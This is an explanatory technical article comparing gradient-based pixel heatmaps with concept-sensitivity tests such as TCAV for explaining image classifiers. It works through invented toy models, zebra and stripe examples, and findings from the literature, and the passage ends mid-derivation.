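# Concept Sensitivity and Pixel Heatmaps: What Each Reveals About an Image Classifier

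## What a pixel heatmap and a concept test each measure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "cab". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. They learn from labelled pictures, and nobody writes down the rule they learn, so researchers have built tools to estimate what a trained network's output depends on. A pixel heatmap, also called a saliency map, scores each pixel of one picture by its importance to the output and usually shows the scores as colours. A concept test gives a single number for a human idea, such as "striped", that measures how the output responds when the network's internal state moves in the direction that represents the idea. Both tools use derivatives, and they differ mainly in whether they vary the picture's pixels or the network's internal state.

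### From pixels to logits

A computer stores a colour picture as a long list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first layer of the network turns this list into a new list, the second layer works on the result, and so on. The numbers a layer produces for a given picture are called the layer's activations. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a non-linear function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

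The last list holds one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network picks the class with the highest one. A final formula turns logits into probabilities, but many explanation methods explain the logit instead. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits to generate images that represent a class, because a class's probability can rise without any increase in its own logit if the logits of other classes fall.

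The network can be split at any layer *l*. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations at that layer for a picture $x$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, from layer *l* to the logit of class *k*. The logit is then $h_k(x) = h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$. The simplest kind of heatmap concerns the whole network, from picture to logit, while a concept test concerns only $h_{l,k}$.

A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change. If raising one input by 0.001 while holding the others fixed raises the logit by 0.002, the derivative of the logit with respect to that input is about 2. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per input. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass, without having to change each pixel separately.

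### The plain gradient heatmap

The simplest heatmap displays the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of each weight measures how important that pixel is. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near any given picture its logit is approximately a weighted sum, with the derivatives at that picture as the weights. To draw the map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour channels' values at each pixel.

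On this reading, bright pixels are the ones that need the least change to move the class score the most. The map therefore measures robustness to small changes in the input. Each pixel's score is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel's value shifts slightly and the others stay fixed. The score applies only to that image and ones very close to it. It doesn't show what would happen if the pixel went black or if a hundred pixels changed together.

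A bright pixel in a heatmap is only sometimes a reason for the classifier's answer. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a network that correctly labels a photograph "rooster", though yellow flowers hide part of the bird. The gradient map marks the flowers because changing their pixels to uncover more of the rooster would probably raise the score, even though yellow flowers are no evidence of a rooster. The gradient measures how the score would change if the pixels changed, which doesn't explain the score itself.

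The opposite error also occurs, when a feature matters a great deal but has a derivative of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, which is usually called saturation. At $x = 2$ the input is responsible for the entire output, but the gradient is zero because a small change in $x$ doesn't change the output.

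Gradient maps also tend to be noisy, with bright pixels in places that look random to a person. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a picture by an amount too small for a human to see. The network classified it correctly throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly. The noise may therefore come from meaningless local variation in the function, although the researchers allowed that it might also accurately reflect how the network works. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which computes related maps over training images, still leaves it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model.

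### Heatmaps that measure something else

Many heatmaps measure how much each pixel contributed to the output rather than how the output responds to small changes, though the two kinds look alike. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain the difference with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. In their example, capital in ten years equals 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But the first investment contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second contributed $10,000. A plain gradient map measures the effect of small changes, as the derivatives do, while several later methods measure contributions.

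Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages each pixel's derivative along a straight line from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the real picture. It then multiplies each average by the pixel's change from baseline to picture, and the resulting scores add up to the difference in output between the two. In the one-input example above, with 0 as the baseline, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average of one half, times a change of 2, gives the input a score of 1, equal to the output.

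*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output among the input pixels. The method works backward through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it in proportion to what they contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

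Samek and colleagues compared the maps on 5,040 photographs by replacing small patches with random values in the order each map ranked them. The class score fell faster with the ranking from relevance propagation than with the one from the gradient. Two of the three researchers had helped to invent relevance propagation, and the test makes large changes to the picture, while a gradient carries little information about the effect of large changes. The result is stronger evidence that the methods measure different things than that one of them is better. The two families are also more closely related than their descriptions suggest. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only non-linear function is the ReLU, one standard form of relevance propagation gives the same scores as multiplying each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value.

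SmoothGrad is closer to the plain gradient map. It averages the gradient maps of about 50 copies of the picture, each with different random noise added, so each score reflects sensitivity across similar pictures rather than at a single one.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass by blocking negative signals at every ReLU. These signals come from units that would lower the activation under study. The resulting pictures are sharper, but the paper notes that the method does not compute "a true gradient".

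Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Convolutional layers keep the picture's spatial layout in a stack of grids, one for each pattern the layer has learned to detect. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight for that pattern, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive part. The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they mainly used, which software enlarges to fit the picture. The map marks regions that support the class but doesn't test individual pixels.

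Of these methods, only the plain gradient directly tests a small change to one pixel, and SmoothGrad averages such tests. Grad-CAM differs from the others because it works with activations, as a concept test does, but its result is still a location in the image.

### Concept sensitivity

The concept test uses the gradient at the inner layer and discards location in the image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. The test relies on a concept vector, a direction in a layer's activations that points from comparison images, often random photographs, towards images a user has collected as examples of the concept. A simple linear classifier supplies the direction.

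A gradient contains the rates of change for steps along each coordinate separately. A directional derivative is the rate for a step that moves all the coordinates together in fixed proportions. Concept sensitivity is the directional derivative of the logit along the concept vector:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

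Here $C$ is the concept, $k$ the class, $l$ the layer, and $v_C^l$ the concept vector, scaled to length 1 so that its length does not affect the result. The dot means multiplying the gradient and the concept vector entry by entry and adding up the products. For a layer with only two activations, a gradient of (3, −1) and a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6) give a sensitivity of 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8. A step of 0.01 towards the concept would then raise the logit by about 0.018. A negative sensitivity would mean that such a step lowers the logit.

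The chain rule of calculus shows how near this is to the plain heatmap. The derivative of the logit with respect to the pixel at position $(a,b)$ is

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot \frac{\partial f_l(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

The first factor is the same gradient as before, and the second is the direction in which that one pixel changes the activations. Both measures therefore multiply the same gradient by a direction. The heatmap uses thousands of directions, one per pixel, while the concept test uses a single direction that a person defined through examples. Concept sensitivity is also as local as the plain map. If the logit has stopped changing along the concept direction, the sensitivity is zero, however much the concept contributed to the logit's current value.

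### One picture or a whole class

A plain heatmap varies one pixel value at a time at the input. A concept test instead shifts the whole list of activations at an inner layer, and the shifted list need not correspond to any actual picture. The heatmap gives one score per pixel, while concept sensitivity is a single number for each concept.

Concept sensitivity is a single number for one image, but it can be pooled across images because "towards striped" is the same direction for every zebra photograph. The TCAV score does this by taking the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. Heatmaps cannot be pooled in this way because the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next, and an average over the two has no clear meaning.

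Kim and colleagues argue against heatmaps on the grounds that each one explains only a single picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about the whole class has to look through the maps one by one and form a judgement. In their example, the maps for two cat photographs differ in how brightly the ears are lit, which leaves it unclear how important ears are to the class "cat". They call a single-picture explanation local and a class-wide one global. Ancona and colleagues use "global" differently, for methods that compare a picture with a baseline, which still explain one picture at a time.

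Their second objection is that the user of a heatmap cannot choose which concept it picks up. The user can choose the output, and so can request a map for "dog" or for "cat" from the same photograph. But unless the network happens to have an output for "ear" or "striped", the user cannot make the map test that concept. A concept test allows this choice, but it covers only the concepts that somebody thought of and collected examples for. A heatmap needs no such preparation and may highlight something nobody had considered. Both objections are about what a map measures. Kim and colleagues tested separately whether people read maps correctly.

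Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) write in *α-TCAV* that pixel-level maps show "where the model looks, but not what concepts it has detected". The first half is a fair description of Grad-CAM, but it overstates what a plain gradient map shows. The bright pixels in a gradient map are places where a small change would affect the model's output, whether or not they supported its answer, as the example of the rooster behind the flowers shows.

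*DECAF* (You, 2026) similarly argues that when a method alters an input and records the size of the model's reaction, the size alone does not settle what the reaction means. Its method, which uses no concept vectors, reveals two versions of a picture step by step, for example one object on two backgrounds, and sorts the differences in output by whether they agree with the final difference, oppose it, or appear along the way and vanish. In an audit of 72 models, among cases with nearly equal reactions, the largest of these three components matched the model's independently measured behaviour 96.4% of the time, against 35.0% for size alone.

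Schnoor and colleagues distinguish two measurements in the concept test. How well the linear classifier separates concept examples from comparison images indicates whether the layer encodes the concept, while concept sensitivity indicates whether the prediction uses it. For example, the classifier may separate striped pictures from plain ones almost perfectly, even though moving the layer's activations in the "striped" direction barely changes the zebra logit.

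## A constructed classifier of 100 pixels

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how a heatmap and a concept test can disagree. The model is invented, as is every other example here without a named source. It takes a grey picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and computes one logit as a weighted sum of the brightnesses. The weights are +0.1 for pixels in odd-numbered columns and −0.1 for those in even-numbered columns. The logit therefore rises as the odd columns get brighter and the even columns get darker, forming vertical stripes.

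### Two models with the same heatmap

In a weighted sum, the derivative with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight. Every pixel here has a derivative of size 0.1, so a heatmap of the absolute values is a uniform square. The map is correct, since no pixel matters more than any other, but it shows no stripes.

The concept test uses the pixels as the layer, so a concept vector is a list of 100 numbers. The stripe direction has +0.1 in odd columns and −0.1 in even ones, and its length is 1 because 100 × 0.1² = 1. The 100 products of weight and entry are each +0.01, and they sum to a sensitivity of 1.0. The brightness direction has +0.1 everywhere, so half of its products are +0.01 and half are −0.01, and the sensitivity is 0.

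In a second model, every weight is +0.1. Its unsigned heatmap is the same uniform square, but its results on the two concept tests are reversed.

| Model | Size of each pixel's derivative | Sensitivity to stripes | Sensitivity to brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating weights | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| All weights +0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

A step of length 1 along the stripe direction changes every pixel by 0.1. Turning a uniform grey picture into full black and white stripes takes five such steps and raises the first model's logit by 5. Changing one pixel by the same amount, 0.5, moves the logit by only 0.05. The concept test adds up many small effects with their signs, but the unsigned map omits the signs, so this sum can't be computed from it.

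### The signed map

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that the problem comes from taking absolute values, and for a linear model they are right. If positive derivatives are coloured red and negative ones blue, the first model's map shows alternating columns of red and blue, while the second model's is solid red. The signed map contains all the model's weights, so anyone who has it can compute the sensitivity to any direction.

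Smilkov and colleagues found that dropping the signs of the gradients, by taking absolute values, gave clearer heatmaps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest that the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one would have opposite gradients. But for handwritten digits that are always white, the sign is informative.

Keeping the signs helps a viewer only if the pattern is recognisable. Suppose the first model's fifty positive and fifty negative weights are scattered at random instead of arranged in columns. The signed map then looks like static. A direction with the same scattered signs still gives a sensitivity of 1.0, while an unrelated random pattern of the same length typically gives about 0.1, positive or negative, because most of its products cancel. The two patterns are easy to tell apart by their sums, but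 not by eye. Nobody would guess the right direction from the map, but a concept test gets its direction from example pictures, so the user never has to recognise the pattern.

Real classifiers also have patterns like this that people can't easily read. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A human observer could not readily connect the signs of its weights with either digit. When they used those signs to shift every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the most damaging direction, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They explain this by the same addition as above. If *n* pixels have weights of average size *m* and each pixel moves by ε in the worst direction, the weighted sum moves by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of pixels however small each change is.

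Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are also vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the path from a picture to its altered version crosses many linear pieces of the network, more than a path in a random direction does. Adding up a signed map gives exact answers for a linear model, but for a deep network it is therefore reliable only for small steps.

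### From pixels to an inner layer

In a network, the concept vector usually belongs to an inner layer. The Jacobian $J$ relates that layer's activations to the pixels. It is a table with one row for each activation and one column for each pixel, and each entry is the rate at which that activation changes when that pixel changes. A small change to the picture, written as a list of pixel changes $u$, changes the activations by $Ju$.

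With $g$ for the gradient of the logit at that layer and $v$ for the concept vector, the chain rule given earlier for a single pixel becomes

$$\text{pixel gradient} = J^\top g, \qquad \text{concept sensitivity} = g \cdot v.$$

The superscript means that rows and columns change places, so that the first formula covers all the pixels at once.

If some pixel change $u$ produces exactly the concept vector, so that $v = Ju$, then

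$$g \cdot v = g \cdot (Ju) = (J^\top g) \cdot u.$$

The concept score is then a weighted sum of the signed heatmap's values, with $u$ as the weights. The defender's reply still holds in principle, although the weights vary from picture to picture because $J$ does.

If no pixel change produces $v$, the heatmap does not determine the concept score, because some list of numbers $n$ is perpendicular to every column of $J$ but not to $v$. Adding $n$ to $g$ leaves the heatmap unchanged but changes the concept score by $n \cdot v$. Two networks can therefore have the same signed heatmap for a picture but differ in their sensitivity to the concept.

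This case should be common in networks with ReLUs. When a ReLU's input is well below zero, a tiny pixel change leaves its activation at zero, so the activation's row in $J$ is all zeros. If the concept examples make that activation positive, the concept vector will usually have a non-zero entry there, which no tiny pixel change can produce.

The size of a concept score also depends on the scale at which the layer stores the concept. In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) give an example with two concepts. Raising the first by one unit adds 0.1 to the output, and raising the second by one unit adds 1. An inner layer stores the first concept at a hundredth of its size. At that layer, concept vectors of length 1 give sensitivities of 10 and 1, which have the right signs but the wrong ranking. Bai and colleagues propose dividing by the squared length of the concept's own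 gradient, which recovers 0.1 and 1. On a set of bird photographs, the choice of scaling barely changed which concepts ranked highest, and they suspect that trained networks rarely have such extreme scales.

### A step that no picture makes

If the stripes move one pixel sideways, the striped classifier's logit goes from +5 to −5. An extra layer can fix this. Let $x$ be the contrast between the columns, from +1 when the odd columns are white and the even ones black to −1 when the colors are reversed. The layer computes two activations, $a = (x, x^2)$, and the logit is the second one, so stripes in either position raise it.

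For a plain grey picture, $x = 0$. The rates of change of the two activations, $(1, 2x)$, are therefore $(1, 0)$, and the gradient at the layer is $(0, 1)$. Their dot product is 0, so the heatmap is blank whether or not it keeps signs. The sensitivity along the direction $(0, 1)$ is 1.

That direction is a natural one to test. Fully striped pictures in the two positions have activations (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and grey pictures have (0, 0), so the average difference is (0, 1). Going from grey to full stripes raises the logit by 1. The gradient misses this increase because the logit is at a local minimum at the grey picture, so the gradient there is zero. On this evidence, the concept test detects a real effect that the heatmap doesn't show.

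No picture has the activations (0, 0.01) that the test produces, because a picture whose second activation is 0.01 has a first activation of 0.1 or −0.1. This doesn't affect the result in this model, since the logit doesn't depend on the first activation. Suppose instead that the logit is the second activation minus the square of the first. The logit is then 0 for every picture, striped or not, but the sensitivity along (0, 1) is still 1 for every picture, and so is the TCAV score. The concept test therefore wrongly indicates that stripes raise the logit, while the blank heatmap correctly shows that no pixel affects it.

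The concept score alone cannot distinguish the two models, but adding stripes to real pictures and watching the logit can, as can the formula of Bai and colleagues if it starts from the pixels. With $x^2$ as the concept, the formula gives 1 for the first model and 0 for the second at every picture except the grey one, where the concept's gradient is zero. The formula requires a differentiable model of the concept, which the user has to train.

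Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied the same danger in experiments that make larger changes to a network's internal state. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, they show that common methods often push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference, but it is misleading if the new state switches on a part of the network that real inputs never use.

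Their worked example has three ReLU units and two classes, A and B, with two typical inputs each. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B input changes the decision to A. For one of the two class-B inputs, this effect comes entirely from the third unit, which is off for every natural input. For the other, it comes from a unit that a class-A input also activates.

Concept sensitivity is less prone to this failure because its step is tiny. At the first class-B input, all three units are off and a tiny step leaves them off, so the sensitivity is zero. Only the full step turns on the third unit. The model with the constant logit shows that concept sensitivity can still fail even with a tiny step.

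How often it happens in practice is uncertain. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions worked through them. On one task, two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying those interventions, so keeping activations close to natural ones offers little protection. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units working outside their natural range, compared with about 30% in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B. All of these interventions were full-sized changes to language models, so the results are a reason for caution about image classifiers but can't be used to estimate their error rate.

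It is also not enough that some picture produces the state in question, because that picture may show no visible sign of the concept. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that makes a picture's inner activations resemble those of a different picture, using changes too slight to notice.

### Saturation and the integrated score

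Both measures multiply by the same gradient $g$, so both fail when $g$ is zero. Suppose a layer has a single activation $a$ that measures how striped the picture is, and the logit is $\min(a, 1)$, the smaller of $a$ and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same saturating function, written differently. At $a = 3$ the derivative is 0, so the heatmap is blank and the concept sensitivity is 0, even though removing the stripes entirely would lower the logit from 1 to 0.

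Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, repair this by carrying integrated gradients over to concepts. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) compares the picture's activations $a$ with baseline activations $a'$, for example those of a black picture:

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \big[(a - a') \cdot v\big] \int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; d\alpha$$

The first factor is the distance between the two states along the concept vector. The second is the average concept sensitivity of $h$, the rest of the network, on the straight line between them. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the distance is 3. The sensitivity is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 afterwards, so its average is 1/3. The score is therefore 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the whole logit. Schrouff and colleagues apply the method to predicted probabilities instead of logits, but the calculation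 is the same.

Like integrated gradients, ICS measures a contribution. With a fixed baseline, reversing the concept vector changes the sign of the plain sensitivity but not of ICS, because both factors in ICS change sign. Scores for different concepts need not add up to the change in the output. For example, suppose the logit is the sum of two activations, both equal to 1, and the baseline is zero. The direction of the first activation has a score of 1, and the diagonal between the two activation directions has a score of 2. These scores sum to 3, but the logit rises by only 2.

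The score depends heavily on the baseline. Schrouff and colleagues propose removing the concept by stepping back a distance λ along the concept vector. The line then runs entirely in the concept's direction, so the integral reduces to the output at the picture minus the output at the baseline. In the saturated example, λ = 3 gives a score of 1, but λ = 1 gives 0 because the baseline, at $a = 2$, is still on the flat part. They warn that a small λ makes every concept look unimportant and a large one makes every direction look relevant, but they don't settle which value to use. An ordinary picture isn't necessarily a neutral baseline either. One of their classifiers, which distinguished vertical bars from horizontal ones, gave a plain white picture a 100% probability of being vertical.

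Removing a concept also changes the activations by a finite amount, so it can again produce activations that no real input would. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline may not match any real input. In their experiments, they could find a visually identical picture whose activations had the concept reversed, while the model's prediction stayed the same.

The path can also hide an input's contribution. *IG2* (2024) uses the function max($x_1$, $x_2 - 1$) with both inputs at 3 and a baseline of zero. The first term is always larger along the straight line between the baseline and the input, so $x_2$ gets a score of zero. But if $x_1$ fell to 0, $x_2$ would keep the output at 2. The paper's method follows a different path to a different baseline and gives $x_2$ some credit. The example concerns ordinary inputs, but two concepts that can substitute for each other at an inner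 layer would cause the same problem.

Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on the classifier of bars, which came in red or green. Changing the colour altered the classifier's output by only 0.0011 on average, yet standard TCAV rated colour as significant in two of three layers. ICS scored colour near zero and orientation at about 50 percentage points, positive for vertical bars and negative for horizontal ones. The result favours ICS, but it isn't clear evidence that fixing saturation made the difference, because ICS also averages sizes instead of counting signs as TCAV does.

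They also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label given pictures "zebra". Accuracy was 69% without explanations, 65% with class-wide concept scores, and 82% with both class-wide scores and ICS scores for the individual picture. No group saw plain sensitivities for individual pictures, so the gain may come from having any score for the individual picture rather than from ICS in particular.

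In a related approach, *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) integrates gradients from a baseline of all-zero activations and weights the results by how strongly each of the layer's detected patterns matches the concept. It also maps where the network recognises the concept, which a concept score doesn't show. The method measures the size of a concept's effect as well as its sign because "grass" and "dimples" could have identical TCAV scores for "golf ball" even if one contributed far more to the prediction.

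## Zebras and stripes: the concept test step by step

To test whether a network's "zebra" logit depends on stripes, a user needs photographs of zebras, examples of striped things and a set of comparison images. The network needs no change or retraining. The striped examples can come from a labelled collection or an image search, and they need not show zebras. Striped shirts and awnings work better than striped animals, because photographs of animals would also bring legs and grass into the concept.

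### From photographs to a direction

The user chooses a layer, runs the striped examples and comparison images through the network up to that layer, and records its activations. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear classifier then separates the two groups of points. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and labels the picture "striped" if the sum exceeds a threshold.

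The points whose weighted sum equals the threshold form a flat boundary. The sum stays the same along this boundary, so the weights, treated as a direction, are perpendicular to it. The concept vector is that direction, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the striped side.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Three striped pictures give (5, 5), (6, 4) and (7, 6), and three comparison pictures give (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The two averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2), which differ by (4, 3). A simple classifier places its boundary halfway between the averages, at right angles to the line joining them. It labels a picture striped if four times the first activation plus three times the second exceeds 26.5, and it classifies all six pictures correctly. Dividing (4, 3) by its length, 5, gives the concept vector (0.8, 0.6). Other linear classifiers weight the six pictures differently and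 would give a slightly different direction.

Even two groups of random photographs produce a vector, so the user has to check that the vector represents the intended concept. Kim and colleagues measured how well the linear classifier sorted pictures that weren't used to fit it. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and other abstract concepts became easier in later layers. They also ranked new pictures by how closely their activations lined up with a concept vector. When they ranked striped pictures by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, which may reflect the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. A concept vector can therefore carry associations the user didn't intend.

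### Ten zebras

The next step is to compute the concept sensitivity for each zebra photograph. The dot product that defines it also has a geometric form. With $g$ for the gradient, $v$ for the concept vector and $\theta$ for the angle between them,

$$g \cdot v = |g|\,|v| \cos\theta = |g| \cos\theta,$$

because $v$ has length 1. The cosine is positive below 90 degrees and negative above it. Unless the gradient is zero, the concept sensitivity is therefore positive exactly when the gradient and the concept vector are less than 90 degrees apart.

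Here are ten invented zebra photographs, tested with the vector (0.8, 0.6).

| Zebra | Gradient | Sensitivity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | 1.8 | 55° |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 10° |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 8° |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 1.2 | 53° |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | 82° |
| 6 | (2, −2) | 0.4 | 82° |
| 7 | (4, 0) | 3.2 | 37° |
| 8 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | 98° |
| 9 | (1, −2) | −0.4 | 100° |
| 10 | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | 80° |

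Eight of the ten sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. This means a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit in 80% of these photographs.

Suppose different comparison images had tilted the concept vector by 16 degrees, to (0.6, 0.8). Zebras 5 and 6 would drop to −0.2 and −0.4, and zebra 8 would rise to 0.2. The score would fall to 0.7, although neither the network nor the zebra photographs had changed. The three zebras whose signs flipped all had angles close to 90 degrees.

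### Refitting against other photographs

The score depends partly on which photographs serve as comparison images, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. If the concept has no consistent effect, they expect the scores to average 0.5. A two-sided t-test compares the actual average with 0.5 by dividing the difference by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. A large result in either direction counts as significant because a concept can consistently raise or lower the logit.

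Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive, so the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Kim and colleagues divide by two, which lowers a limit of 0.05 to 0.025. The textbook chapter *07.3 concepts* divides by the number of concepts instead. A large study might test three concepts at ten layers, which makes 30 tests. If no concept had any effect, a limit of 0.025 would still produce 0.75 false positives on average. In practice, users may do much less checking. For example, the chapter's own zebra example uses 10 random sets of 50 images each and omits the correction.

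Passing the test doesn't make a concept important. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045 and the average lies more than four standard errors from 0.5. The result is highly significant, but the concept raises the logit in barely more than half of the images.

The test also has a design weakness because it redraws the comparison images but keeps the same concept examples. Suppose the "concept" is a fixed set of 50 random photographs with nothing in common. Their average activations will differ slightly from those of photographs in general, and every refit will include this accidental difference. If the vector is the difference of averages, each comparison set has 50 images, and the accidental difference is of typical size, about 84% of refits will give a particular zebra photograph the same sign. When most zebras have similar gradients,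 the average score will be near 0.84 or 0.16, and 500 refits will make this meaningless concept look significant. It is safer to treat many other random sets as concepts too, and check whether the score for stripes stands out from theirs.

### Striped compared with dotted and meshed

Related concepts tend to have overlapping vectors. Pictures of dotted and striped fabrics both show close-up, regular textures, unlike random photographs, so the vector for "dotted" may point partly towards stripes. Relative concept vectors reduce this overlap. To make one for "striped", Kim and colleagues replace the random photographs with pictures of dotted and meshed textures. The features that all three textures share then largely cancel out, and the vector represents what distinguishes stripes from the other two.

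Changing the comparison images also changes what the score measures. Suppose that moving from random photographs to striped ones raises the zebra logit by 3, and moving to dotted ones raises it by 2. Both concepts then have positive sensitivity relative to random photographs. If striped images are the comparison instead, moving to dotted ones lowers the logit by 1, so "dotted" has negative sensitivity. A low relative score therefore means that a concept matters less than its rivals. It doesn't show that the concept has no effect or counts against the class.

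### Findings on GoogLeNet and Inception V3

Kim and colleagues used relative vectors to test every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3, two widely used photo classifiers. Several results matched common sense. Stripes mattered for "zebra", red for "fire engine" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". Stripes, a texture concept, already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers.

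Other results pointed to social bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. The class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a concept for a particular race, and this effect grew stronger towards the final layer. Earlier researchers had noticed the link between ping-pong balls and race, and the concept test measured its strength.

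For "dumbbell", the team collected only 30 pictures per concept from an image search, and "arms" came out as more important than the alternatives. This result has some independent support, because a picture other researchers had generated of what a network associates with dumbbells included an arm holding one. Agreement with common sense is weaker evidence for the other concepts, because no independent source shows how much these networks rely on red or stripes.

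The significance test also removed a result that looked wrong, a high score for "dotted" on "zebra" at one middle layer of GoogLeNet. The scores weren't consistent enough across refits to pass, so the team discarded every "dotted" vector at that layer. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras. The test can therefore filter out some accidental directions, despite the weakness described above.

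Kim and colleagues also altered images so that the network misclassified them as zebras. One was essentially random noise, which the network classified as a zebra with 100% confidence. TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The team suggests that an unusual distribution could signal manipulated images, but says this may not be enough to build a defence against them.

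### Counting signs

The TCAV score ignores the size of each sensitivity. Ten zebra photographs with sensitivities of +0.001 would score 1.0, while the ten in the table score 0.8 even though their average sensitivity is about a thousand times larger. Nine sensitivities of −0.001 and one of +5 would score 0.1, although the positive one is far larger than the others. Sensitivities of exactly zero count the same as negative ones, as Schnoor and colleagues point out. A score of 0 can therefore mean that stripes lower the logit in every photograph, or that the logit doesn't respond to stripes at all.

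Kim and colleagues note that a user could take the size of the sensitivities into account instead. *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for Captum, a software library of explanation tools, describes combining sensitivities by either sign or size. Using only the signs avoids the scale problem described earlier, which makes scores easier to compare across layers, but it can't show how much a concept matters.

The score is even less informative near the end of a network. In many classifiers, the last step from activations to logits is a weighted sum. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) shows that at the layer before this step, the zebra logit's gradient is the same for every photograph and equals the logit's weights. Every photograph therefore has the same sensitivity, and a single fit can only give a score of 0 or 1. An average of 0.7 over many refits at this layer means that 70% of the refits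 gave a positive sensitivity, not that stripes help in 70% of zebra photographs.

The researchers trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where about 99% of blond people wear no necktie. A network could therefore learn neckties as a sign of non-blond hair. They tested the last convolutional layer of Inception V3, whose output only passes through averaging and a weighted sum. Refitting the necktie vector 30 times with a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, gave an average score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen of 0 would produce these figures. When the researchers instead used the difference between the groups' average activations as the vector, every refit scored 1. The near-neutral average came from the fitting method and was not evidence that neckties didn't matter.

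### When more pictures don't settle the score

Using more random comparison images makes the concept vector steadier. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild conditions that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random comparison images, so ten times as many images cut the variance to a tenth. The sensitivity of any one photograph is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so its variance shrinks at the same rate.

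The TCAV score can behave differently, because each photograph contributes only a sign. Schnoor and colleagues use a simple model to explain why. Let a photograph's true sensitivity be $\mu$, and let the estimate vary around it with variance $\sigma^2/N$, following a normal distribution. The probability of a positive sign is then

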